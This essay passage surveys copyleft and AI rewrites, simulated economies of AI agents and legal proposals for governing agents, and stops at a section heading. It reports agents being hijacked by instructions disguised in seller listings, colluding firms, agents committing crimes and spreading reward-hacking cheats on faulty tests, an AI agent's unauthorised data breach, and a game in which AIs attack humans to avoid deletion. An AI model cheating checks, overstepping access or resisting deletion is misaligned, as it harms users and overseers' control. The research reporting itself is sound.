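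Programmers who release code under copyleft usually have to enforce it themselves. A Munich court upheld the GPL in 2004, and an American appeals court ruled in 2008 that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence could infringe copyright. Copyright treaties let programmers sue in most countries where a copier does business, but they have to notice the copying first, which is difficult when a company distributes a program only in compiled form. If the company keeps the program on its own servers, the ordinary GPL does not require it to share anything.

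AI has given developers another way to avoid copyleft. Chardet is a widely used library that detects the character encoding of text files. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a version he had rewritten with Claude and changed its licence from a form of copyleft to MIT. Mark Pilgrim, the library's creator, objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. Blanchard answered that a comparison tool had found less than 2 per cent similarity between the new code and any earlier version.

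Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does, so anyone may write a new program that does the same job. Companies that want to be safe from infringement claims use a clean room, in which one team describes what the old program does and a second team, which has never seen its code, writes the new one. Blanchard had worked on the old code for years, and Claude had probably seen it in training. This makes independent creation harder to show, though it does not prove copying. Courts can also find infringement in a program's detailed structure even when few lines match. If Claude wrote most of the new version, it is unclear whether anyone owns the copyright. If no one does, the MIT licence has little to cover.

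Even if lawful, such rewrites change what copyleft can achieve. Suppose a company would pay up to 50 to keep its improvements secret. If programmers would charge 500 to rewrite the library from scratch, the company either shares its improvements or does without the library. If an AI model can do the work for 5, the company rewrites the library and shares nothing. Copyleft relied on rewriting being expensive, but so did much of the commercial software industry, and volunteers can use the same tools to make free replacements for programs that companies sell.

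### What each arrangement rewards

| Arrangement | What it rewards | What it loses | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong property | Making things that others will pay for, but also buying up rights in order to sue | Uses worth less than the price, or needing too many permissions | Courts, one country at a time |
| Paid access | Supplying fresh material, and controlling the gate | Users who cannot pay, if everyone faces one price | Whoever runs the server, for users anywhere |
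| Commons | Improving what one already uses, and selling services around it | Improvements that help many users a little | Authors, if they notice a breach and can sue |
| No property | Copying quickly, and keeping one's own work secret | Work that pays only if others cannot copy it | Nobody |

Prices that vary by user can reduce the waste from exclusion. If the compiler of the database could charge twenty firms 10 each and the other forty 2 each, all sixty would use it and his profit would rise from 100 to 180. He would have to tell the two groups apart and stop the second from reselling to the first. The firms would gain nothing, since each would pay the full amount the database is worth to it.

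A commons works well for a different kind of contribution, one that is worth its cost to the contributor alone. A firm that loses 8 a year to a fault in a shared program will spend 5 to fix it, whoever else benefits, and it may as well publish the fix so that others help maintain it. But if a new feature would cost 20 to write and be worth 2 to each of forty firms, no firm will write it alone, even though it would be worth 80 to them together. Each firm could pay 0.5 to a foundation that hires a programmer, but without an enforceable charge, each would prefer that the others paid.

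## Experiments with markets and societies of AI agents

AI agents have also begun to trade and work with one another directly. These are AI systems that use tools, money or accounts to carry out tasks over many steps. Researchers can put the same agents under different rules and run the same week several times, which historians of feuds cannot do. But it can be hard to tell whether an agent cheats because the rules reward cheating or only because its instructions describe a troublemaker.

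### Sixty-nine employees and their agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee had 100 dollars to spend and took less than ten minutes to tell Claude what to sell and what to look for. The agents then advertised and haggled in an office chat channel without consulting the employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

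All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel as simulations, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. In these mixed markets, Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less; the median price was 12 dollars. The same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did.

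The employees did not notice the difference, and rated Opus's and Haiku's deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not clearly change its results.

The colleagues traded voluntarily and nobody cheated, but agents of unequal quality could still start a positional race. If a seller and a buyer both upgrade to Opus, the better model, the price ends up roughly where it started and both pay for the upgrade. The upgrades would still have some value, because Opus also closed more deals.

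### When sellers lie

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where some agents shop for a restaurant meal or a building contractor and others represent the businesses. They let some businesses post dishonest descriptions containing invented awards and reviews, false warnings about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent.

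These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and the disguised instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

Whether fraud is profitable depends on which AI models customers use as their agents. Suppose three businesses would otherwise share the customers equally, and one of them lies and wins every customer whose agent is gullible. If careful agents merely ignore the lies, the liar still gets a third of their business, so lying is profitable as soon as any agents are gullible. If careful agents refuse to deal with liars, lying is profitable only when more than a third of agents are gullible. Agents that resist manipulation protect their owners, but they protect other people only if they also refuse to deal with the manipulator.

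Every model tested was also biased towards the first offer that arrived, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, so a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices. The same incentive leads trading firms to compete over microseconds, and delivering offers in batches could weaken it here too.

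These models are more than a year old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The customers and businesses were also fictional, and none learned from one trade to the next. Customers could not avoid a business that had cheated them before, and a business that profited from cheating could not expand.

### Trade that nobody asked for

Both of those experiments assigned agents the role of buyer or seller. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether trade would begin without such roles. They put six identical agents in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them. The agents could talk, vote and give one another energy, but had no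 instructions on whether or how to do so.

In twelve such worlds, the agents made 86 transfers of energy, including some loans. Thirty-two of these gave an agent that was about to drop out enough energy to cover its next daily charge. In a world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but transferred nothing. Zhang and Shang conclude that the agents needed something to produce before they would trade. But they ran only one world without puzzles, and two of the twelve worlds with puzzles had no transfers either, so the result may be due to chance.

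Their evidence on political power is better. In six of the twelve worlds, an elected leader decided who could work on each puzzle. In the other six, the agents elected a leader the same way, but a computer assigned the work at random. Giving leaders control over the work raised inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, in both the GPT and the DeepSeek worlds. Leaders assigned more of the work to themselves, and some candidates promised work in exchange for votes. But the worlds where leaders had control also had fewer days on which work went unassigned, and agents went without work for shorter periods. This resembles the bargain in a limited-access order.

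In four more worlds, energy was only a number on the screen and no agent could drop out. Transfers almost stopped, falling to 1 from 41 in the comparable worlds. But the agents still held 89 contested elections and kept 9 of their 36 promises of work. Perhaps they wanted the work for its own sake. They may also have been imitating election campaigns, which are common in language models' training data.

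These were poor economies. In the twelve main worlds the agents earned 944 units and spent about 1,470 on calls to their own models.

### Fines that cost more than collusion earns

Sellers can also gain at their customers' expense by agreeing not to compete. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with two firms, each run by an AI agent. Both firms can make the same two goods, and each can make one of them more cheaply. Every round, the firms decide how much of each good to produce, and the price of a good falls as its total output rises.

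Suppose two firms can each make two goods. Each firm makes a different good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the price of each good is 100 minus half its total output. If the firms compete in both goods, the price of each is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Either firm could earn 200 more by also selling some of its rival's good, so this division lasts only while each expects the other to retaliate. In repeated markets, AI agents often divide the goods this way without exchanging messages.

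Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules. Some firms had no restrictions, and some had a written ban on collusion in their instructions. In the third group, a program checked the public sales figures for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could earn credits by competing again, and they received a notice of their status each round.

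| Rules | Markets with severe collusion | Average collusion score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and fines | 6% | 1.82 |

The example shows why the fines could work. Collusion earns a firm about 356 more per round, and the lowest fine is 630, so that fine deters a firm that expects to be caught more than 57 per cent of the time. The highest fine deters a firm that expects to be caught more than about 20 per cent of the time.

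Each row of results covers 90 markets. Fines reduced the average score in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban was unreliable, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The notices alone did not prevent collusion either, since the program had to act in 81 of the 90 markets and imposed 427 fines.

The main doubt is how much the fines reduced collusion itself. The program looked for firms that specialised and dominated a good, and the researchers used the same signs to score collusion, so the agents may have learned partly to avoid looking like a cartel. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but part of that drop was the fines themselves, so it is unclear how much customers gained.

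### Crime in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that fines had much less effect in a simulated town they built to compare punishing crimes with preventing them, described in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They modelled the town on Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI in which a population running on the model Grok had turned violent and died out within four days. They used only Grok, to test their rules on the worst case.

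Ten agents with different personalities each took one turn per simulated hour for two or three days. They could work for credits to buy energy, and they died if they went ten hours without it. They could also punch, intimidate or rob one another, or burn down buildings. In most of the experiments, attacking another agent raised the attacker's Influence, a score that determined its pay for work.

The second of their four studies compared four sets of rules over five runs each. Under two of them, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender lost Influence if the report was proven. One of these had no reliable record, and reports succeeded as often as police in New South Wales take action over similar crimes, such as 30 per cent of the time for a punch. The other kept a signed record of every action, so the system could prove any accurate report. Under the last set of rules, a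 program blocked every attempted crime.

| Rules | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 |
| Crimes refused in advance | 0 | 0 |

One agent, Anchor, committed about 90 per cent of the crimes in this study, and was instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict". With Anchor included, punishment seems to have increased crime. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when they could expect punishment, and fewest when proof was certain. Runs under identical rules varied widely, so five runs are too few to be sure of either pattern.

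Few victims reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to do so. In the third study, they could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. In the group with the signed record, 92 per cent of reports were proved and there were 118 crimes, compared with 42 per cent and 154 crimes in the group without it. The researchers had also told agents in the group with the record that the system always proved a reported crime, so the warning may have mattered as much as the proof. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments, and punished agents typically committed another crime one hour later. Offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them.

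Crime was still profitable, so these results don't show that AI agents ignore deterrence. An act of intimidation earned 80 Influence, and an offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 even when proof was certain, so a purely calculating agent would have carried on. Deterring such an agent would have taken a penalty above about 240. But a larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed the effects of Influence, crime fell in only three of six comparisons, which suggests that Anchor was following its profile and not the rewards.

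Blocking crimes in advance worked every time, but the program only had to block 4 of the agents' 39 possible actions. It could recognise those four because the simulation labels actions such as punching, but it could not have recognised a misleading promise. In an earlier run that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and turned to punching. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly punishments or a court.

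### A dishonest host

Someone has to run the program that refuses crimes. In the fourth study, the agents belonged to three organisations, and one of these ran the program, hosted the town and judged all complaints. There were no crimes while the host was honest, but when it cheated, it let its own agents' crimes through and erased them from the log. Anchor, which belonged to the host, committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against other organisations' agents.

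The same cheating achieved nothing when every organisation kept its own copy of the record and none could judge its own agents. This result follows largely from the design, because the researchers scripted the cheating and only one organisation cheated. Two of the researchers also designed the record-keeping protocol, although they registered their plans in advance and published the data. The agents' own behaviour was less predictable. Victims complained more on the second day than on the first, although no complaint had succeeded, and nobody proposed expelling an agent of the dishonest host.

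### Punishment that agents only read about

Other experiments use a model to predict how people would behave. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) created 10,000 agents whose profiles reflected the populations of four unnamed countries. Each agent faced a single temptation, such as a chance to shoplift from a luxury store. Simulated crime rose sharply when the researchers told the agents that people rarely got into trouble for it, and fell steadily as the threatened punishment became more severe.

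These agents chose once and were never punished. They were completing a story about a person, and language models are trained on a lot of text about people deterred by punishment. So the result does not contradict Anchor's behaviour, and it is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to losing its own money.

The two models also disagreed widely. For one developed country with an official assault rate of 0.26 per cent, Qwen2.5-72B produced 0.25 per cent and Llama 3.3-70B produced 12 per cent. For one developing country, Llama produced 36 per cent against an official 0.01 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that poor countries under-record crime, but that could hardly account for such a gap. Qwen's close match may be partly luck, since the official rate is recorded crimes per person and the simulated rate is the share of people who give in to one temptation.

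In smaller simulations, Wang and colleagues varied the legal system around a conflict over labour exploitation. Language models acted as the legislature, the courts and the enforcers, and a corruption setting altered some verdicts at random. Vulnerable people fared better under a transparent legal system that worked well and adapted its laws to new abuses. This is what one would expect, but because another language model decided the consequences of each action, the experiment may mostly reveal assumptions built into language models about how corrupt courts affect vulnerable people.

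### Cheating that spreads even after rejection

In all these experiments, the rules act on each offender separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how one agent's cheating affects others. The design and predictions of each experiment were fixed in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish honestly.

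Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When they worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions about the system accepting code that passes the tests. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

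Some other models behaved similarly. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result may not hold for every Claude model.

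Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them also cheated. In another, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent when agents were shown a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code could not pass.

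Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The habit lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated on the next problem too, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

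Honest agents could slow the spread of the cheat if they warned their teammates early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, but 82 per cent did if it had been accepted there.

These results count against enforcement that allows an action first and reviews it later. Suppose ten agents see a cheat while it is marked as accepted, and ten more see it after a reviewer has rejected it. At the rates Vaid found, about nine of the first ten and three of the second ten would cheat. Punishing the original offender does nothing about those twelve. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but none of the experiments tested this.

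The agents that cheated lost nothing when they were caught, so these results do not show that penalties after the fact are useless. In the collusion experiment, fines came after the offence and still worked, probably because they were frequent and exceeded what the offence earned.

### Do better strategies spread?

Strategies that earn more tend to spread, but most of these experiments test only part of that process.

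| Experiment | Models | What an agent could gain or lose | Same result across models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two Claude models | Its owner's goods and money | Only Claude tested |
| Bansal and colleagues | GPT, Claude, Gemini and open models | A simulated payment | Yes for first offers, no for fraud |
| Zhang and Shang | GPT and DeepSeek | Energy it needed to continue | Yes for the leader's power |
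| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | GPT, Grok and Gemini | Simulated profit | Yes |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | One Grok model | Energy, credits and Influence | Only Grok tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama and Qwen | Nothing | No for crime rates |
| Vaid | Five OpenAI models, one Claude, two open models | Acceptance of its work | Yes, except for Claude |

In Zhang and Shang's worlds and in the simulated town, agents could be removed for earning too little, but nobody replaced them with copies of more successful agents. Cheating spread by imitation in Vaid's networks, but the cheats received no reward except, in some experiments, the word "accepted". The collusion experiment comes closest to a test of incentives, because its agents adjusted to profits and fines over many rounds. But they pursued profit only because they were instructed to.

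Differences between models are also easy to overstate. In the original Emergence World, five populations started from the same position and ended anywhere from stable government to extinction, depending on the model, but Emergence AI ran each world only once. In the first study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, three runs with the same model and no enforcement ranged from 0 to 33 crimes.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a true society of agents needs common rules and a large population whose members have real autonomy and their own objectives, and interact over a long time. It finds that existing systems meet only some of these conditions. Two firms in a simulated market are too few, and Vaid's 256 programmers had no conflicting interests.

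A direct test of whether better strategies spread would give each agent an owner who could see what every strategy earned and change the agent's model or instructions between rounds. This test might lead to a different conclusion about punishment, because a fine that Anchor ignored could still persuade its owner to rewrite Anchor's profile.

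## Proposals for a legal order among AI agents

Outside the laboratory, AI agents already act under laws written for people and companies. These laws work tolerably well when an agent has a known owner who can pay. Most proposals for new laws are meant for cases where the owner is unknown, cannot pay or cannot control the agent.

### Who answers for an agent today

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That year, OpenAI's agents also breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

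In both cases it was fairly clear who should be held responsible. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it, but OpenAI owned these agents, and it can be sued and has money to pay. It is less clear what OpenAI would be liable for. Computer-crime laws mostly deal with people who break in on purpose. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, generally requires intentional access without permission, which is hard to prove if no employee meant the agent to break in. A victim could sue for negligence instead, but would have to show that the company had not taken reasonable care, and courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. The Australian delay points to a more basic problem, which is that a victim cannot sue over a breach it doesn't know about.

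An agent with no owner is much harder to deal with. Suppose somebody starts an agent on rented servers, gives it a cryptocurrency account, and then disappears. The agent keeps earning enough to pay its own bills. If it defrauds a customer, the customer has nobody to sue. The developer of the underlying model will say that it had no control over the agent. The server company can shut the agent down once it learns of the fraud, but that does not compensate the customer.

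*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that maritime law solved a similar problem by letting courts hear claims against the ship itself when its owner was far away or unknown. A court can hold the ship in port and sell it to pay the claim. An agent's money would be harder to seize because the agent can move it in seconds, whereas a ship eventually has to enter a port.

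### Registering agents

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that markets depend on a system of identification that people take for granted. In the fourth century BC, the Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames on its subjects so it could tax and conscript them. In Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. Nothing comparable exists for AI agents, so Hadfield and Koh want governments to build registers of agents, records of their past conduct, and digital institutions that can settle disputes.

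Two proposals would make a registered agent accountable. One is to name a person or company that answers for everything the agent does. This gives victims somebody to sue, but few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users increasingly give agents very general instructions. The other is to make the agent a legal person, as the law already does with companies. It would then need assets that a court could seize. If an agent with $1,000 causes $50,000 of damage, the victim can recover at most $1,000 from it, so a sensible law would also require insurance or a large deposit.

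A permanent blacklist would exclude an agent that broke one contract by accident, but if records of breaches expire quickly, agents lose little by cheating. Agents may also be able to falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down when long-lived parties can manipulate their records. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, much like those for human professionals.

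Chaffer and colleagues would build more of the legal order into software and rely less on any single government. Each agent would have a non-transferable digital identity. Software would check the agent's planned actions against machine-readable rules, decentralised arbitrators would settle disputes, and insurers would price the risk of dealing with it. The agent's identity, obligations and past judgments would carry over between platforms.

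The fixed identity is mainly meant to stop "identity shedding", in which an agent keeps its money and skills but discards its debts and bad reputation. However, a token cannot stop an owner from starting a new agent without one. It works only if banks, marketplaces and other agents refuse to deal with unregistered agents, even though each could earn money by making an exception.

### Agency law and its limits

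*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and employees. A user might tell an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. An employee given the same instruction would know that it did not authorise fraud, and roughly when to ask before taking a risk. Agency law has long dealt with such questions of authority and loyalty.

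Kolt thinks that agency law's usual remedies will work poorly on AI agents. A bonus or a fine will not influence an agent that does not value money. A developer could train an agent to value its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, which incentives do little to fix. People cannot monitor agents that work much faster than they do, and other AI systems used as monitors may fail in the same ways as the agents.

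Kolt wants labels that identify agents, logs of what they do, real-time surveillance, and more access for outside auditors. He would place liability on the people and companies that develop, supply and use agents, though dividing responsibility among them is hard. He also argues that an agent should not be completely loyal to its user, because such an agent would readily harm other people for its user's benefit.

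Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more hopeful about incentives. They argue that an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, so the threat of losing them should influence it even if it does not value money for its own sake. This argument requires agents to pursue fairly stable goals for long periods. Hadfield and Koh note that researchers have recently disputed whether language models have stable preferences at all. In simulations, fines reduced collusion between AI firms but did little to restrain an agent instructed to provoke conflict. Kolt's caution is therefore reasonable for agents that carry out short errands, but Arbel and colleagues may be right about agents that run a business for years.

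### Companies run by AI

A court must identify an AI agent before it can punish it. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who asks an AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because some agent has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest all say they followed instructions.

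Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents act through a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so a victim would not need to work out which copy of an AI system had acted. The victim could identify the company from the certificate and its human owners from a register.

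They also expect competition to make A-corps more orderly. The AI managing a company would risk its resources if it shared the certificate with agents that had other goals, so it would have a reason to check its subordinates. Companies with careless managers would lose their money and close. In the long run, most survivors would act as if they had a consistent purpose, and would avoid breaking the law when breaking it cost more than it earned. But many expensive failures may come first, and competition would also favour companies that were good at avoiding detection.

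### Markets kept partly separate

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry more about the market as a whole than about the individual agent. They classify agent markets by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by whether they are open to the human economy or closed off from it. They think the world is heading for a large, open market that nobody designed.

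A crash among agents could spread to everybody else before people had time to react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which automated trading probably made worse, American shares briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents might trade in their own currency, with controls on converting it into ordinary money. They also suggest using auctions to divide resources fairly and directing some agent markets towards public goals such as scientific research.

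A completely closed market would be useless, because people want agents to book real hotels and buy real goods. But every useful connection to the human economy can also spread a crisis. No single company can keep the agent and human economies apart. If ten platforms require conversion through a slow, supervised exchange, an eleventh can attract customers by letting agents pay directly in dollars. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that separation would require collective action, so they consider the unplanned, open market the default.

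### A game between people and AIs

The most ambitious proposal, Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), would give AIs rights to protect humans. It considers AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from their owners'. Today the owner may delete or retrain such an AI at any time, and the police and courts would side with the owner. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first.

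Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning it tries to disable the other permanently, or leaves the other alone.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The combined payoff is largest, at 6,000, when people and AIs both keep the peace. But if the AIs expect people to leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If they expect an attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for them in both cases. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and the combined payoff is only 2,000. Threatening to punish the AIs does not deter them, because they already expect people to delete them.

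One might instead give AIs a right not to be deleted while still making them work for their owners. Suppose this protection raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers its owner's from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better to obey than to fight for 1,000, and its owner still prefers 3,500 to the 3,000 he would get by leaving it alone. But the solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the owner has to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That leaves him with less than 2,999, so he does better to leave the AI alone, and the unrestrained AI then does better to attack. AIs also have reason to doubt that people will keep a protection that costs them money.

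Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one for an AI to design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. Unlike a right that only protects the AI, the right to make contracts also benefits the side that grants it.

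### What the game needs to work

The figure of 1,667 trades is correct only if a gain in thirty years is worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later gains counted for less, the two sides would generally just need more trades, but this works only if the trades come quickly enough. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one trade a week is worth only about 3,200 today, even if it continues forever, so attacking still yields more. One trade a day is worth about 22,000. Peace therefore depends on how much the two sides trade each year compared with what one of them could seize.

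Even then, both sides may still attack, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack and get 1,000 than to keep trading and get nothing. If future trade is worth 6,000, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 22,000, a chance of about 6 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that law may matter partly because it helps each side know what to expect from the other.

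The game also fixes the reward for attacking at 5,000, although trade would make both sides richer and give an attacker more to take. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power because much more powerful AIs could expect to win an attack with few losses. They would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private, since any of these could suddenly change the balance of power.

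They cite some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. This evidence comes from people of similar abilities who expected to keep living near one another. Even among people, trade is not always enough to prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

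### Whether people will have anything to sell

The argument also requires people to remain useful to AIs. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her taxes in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage. Similarly, people might maintain computers for an AI that could do the job better itself, if the AI's computing time were valuable enough.

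An AI can copy itself, however, so its scarce resource will probably be chips or energy rather than time. Hiring people saves chips, but if energy is scarce, people become expensive because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would gain by seizing the power supply and leaving people without it. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. The accountant gets the work at 300 dollars, but if the lawyer could finish her taxes in one minute, she would pay him at most about 17 dollars, the value of that minute.

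Under the proposal, people would also need a reason to spend billions training an AI that kept its own earnings. The A-corp would partly solve this, because people would own the company and could receive its profits. But if these owners could dismiss the managing AI or close the company at will, they would bring back the insecurity that Salib and Goldstein want to remove.

### Hanson's case for law over values

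The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after attending a workshop where most researchers thought it very important to give future robots the right values. Hanson argued that what robots want matters much less if they can get it only through voluntary exchange. He compared living among robots to moving to another country. Someone choosing a country mainly wants useful trading partners and protection from theft and violence, and pays much less attention to what the inhabitants say in surveys of their values. He thought people should judge robots by similar standards.

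Hanson expected that robots would eventually become far more capable than people, who would resemble retirees with savings but few skills to sell. He believed people could still live comfortably if robots kept the peace with them through the same law they used among themselves. Robots would then hesitate to seize human property, because doing so would weaken the rules that protected their own. This argument is broader than Salib and Goldstein's because it does not require human labour to remain valuable.

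The weak point of these proposals is their assumption that everyone will share the same law. Many societies have protected property among insiders while taking it from outsiders, as the United States did with Native American land. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent for their wealth. This frightened other traders and damaged Portuguese commerce, as Hanson's argument would predict, but it did not save the merchants. AI systems could easily distinguish people from other AIs, so they could protect one another's property while taking people's. A shared law would protect people more reliably if companies, pension funds and AI systems held property together, so that nobody could seize the human share without disrupting everyone else's.

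### Copies that escape punishment

Most legal penalties are designed for offenders who cannot copy themselves. Suppose an AI agent owns 1,000 dollars and could gain 50 by fraud. If it faces a 50 percent chance of a 120 dollar penalty, its expected loss is 60 dollars, so it stays honest. But it could make a copy, give the copy 10 dollars, and have it commit the fraud and send back the proceeds. A court that caught the copy could collect only 10 dollars, so the expected loss would fall to 5. Deleting the copy would not deter the original either, because the original could make another.

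Giving each agent an equal share also fails if owners can copy their agents. If every agent entered an auction with 100 units of currency, an owner who made nine copies of one agent would have 1,000 units to spend. A rule of one share per registered human would prevent this, but only if the register excluded invented people.

One obvious proposal is a rule for what a copy of an agent inherits. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney (2026) shows how much can depend on that rule. In a simulation, sixteen software planners and their sixteen exact copies completed 64 route-planning tasks for eight customers. Under one set of rules, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and kept its pay. Under another, the copies were temporary workers with no accounts, and the original's owner collected the money. Under a third, a copy inherited the original's commitments but not its money, and the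 whole family of copies shared the duty to complete each task.

The planners did the same work each time, but the first and third arrangements had 40 economic participants and the second had 24. Every task succeeded, so the simulation did not test what happens when a shared duty goes unmet, and it gave the planners no opportunity to cheat. It shows that lawmakers have a choice, but it does not show which option works best.

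If the original had to pay for its copy's fraud, the penalty of 120 would deter it again. But making all copies liable for one another would be unfair, because thousands of unrelated customers may use copies of one model, and all of them would have to pay when one customer's agent committed fraud. The A-corp avoids this by making the company that authorised the act liable. Courts would still need to look behind companies set up with 10 dollars to take the blame, as they sometimes do with ordinary shell companies.

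### An enforcer stronger than the strongest agent

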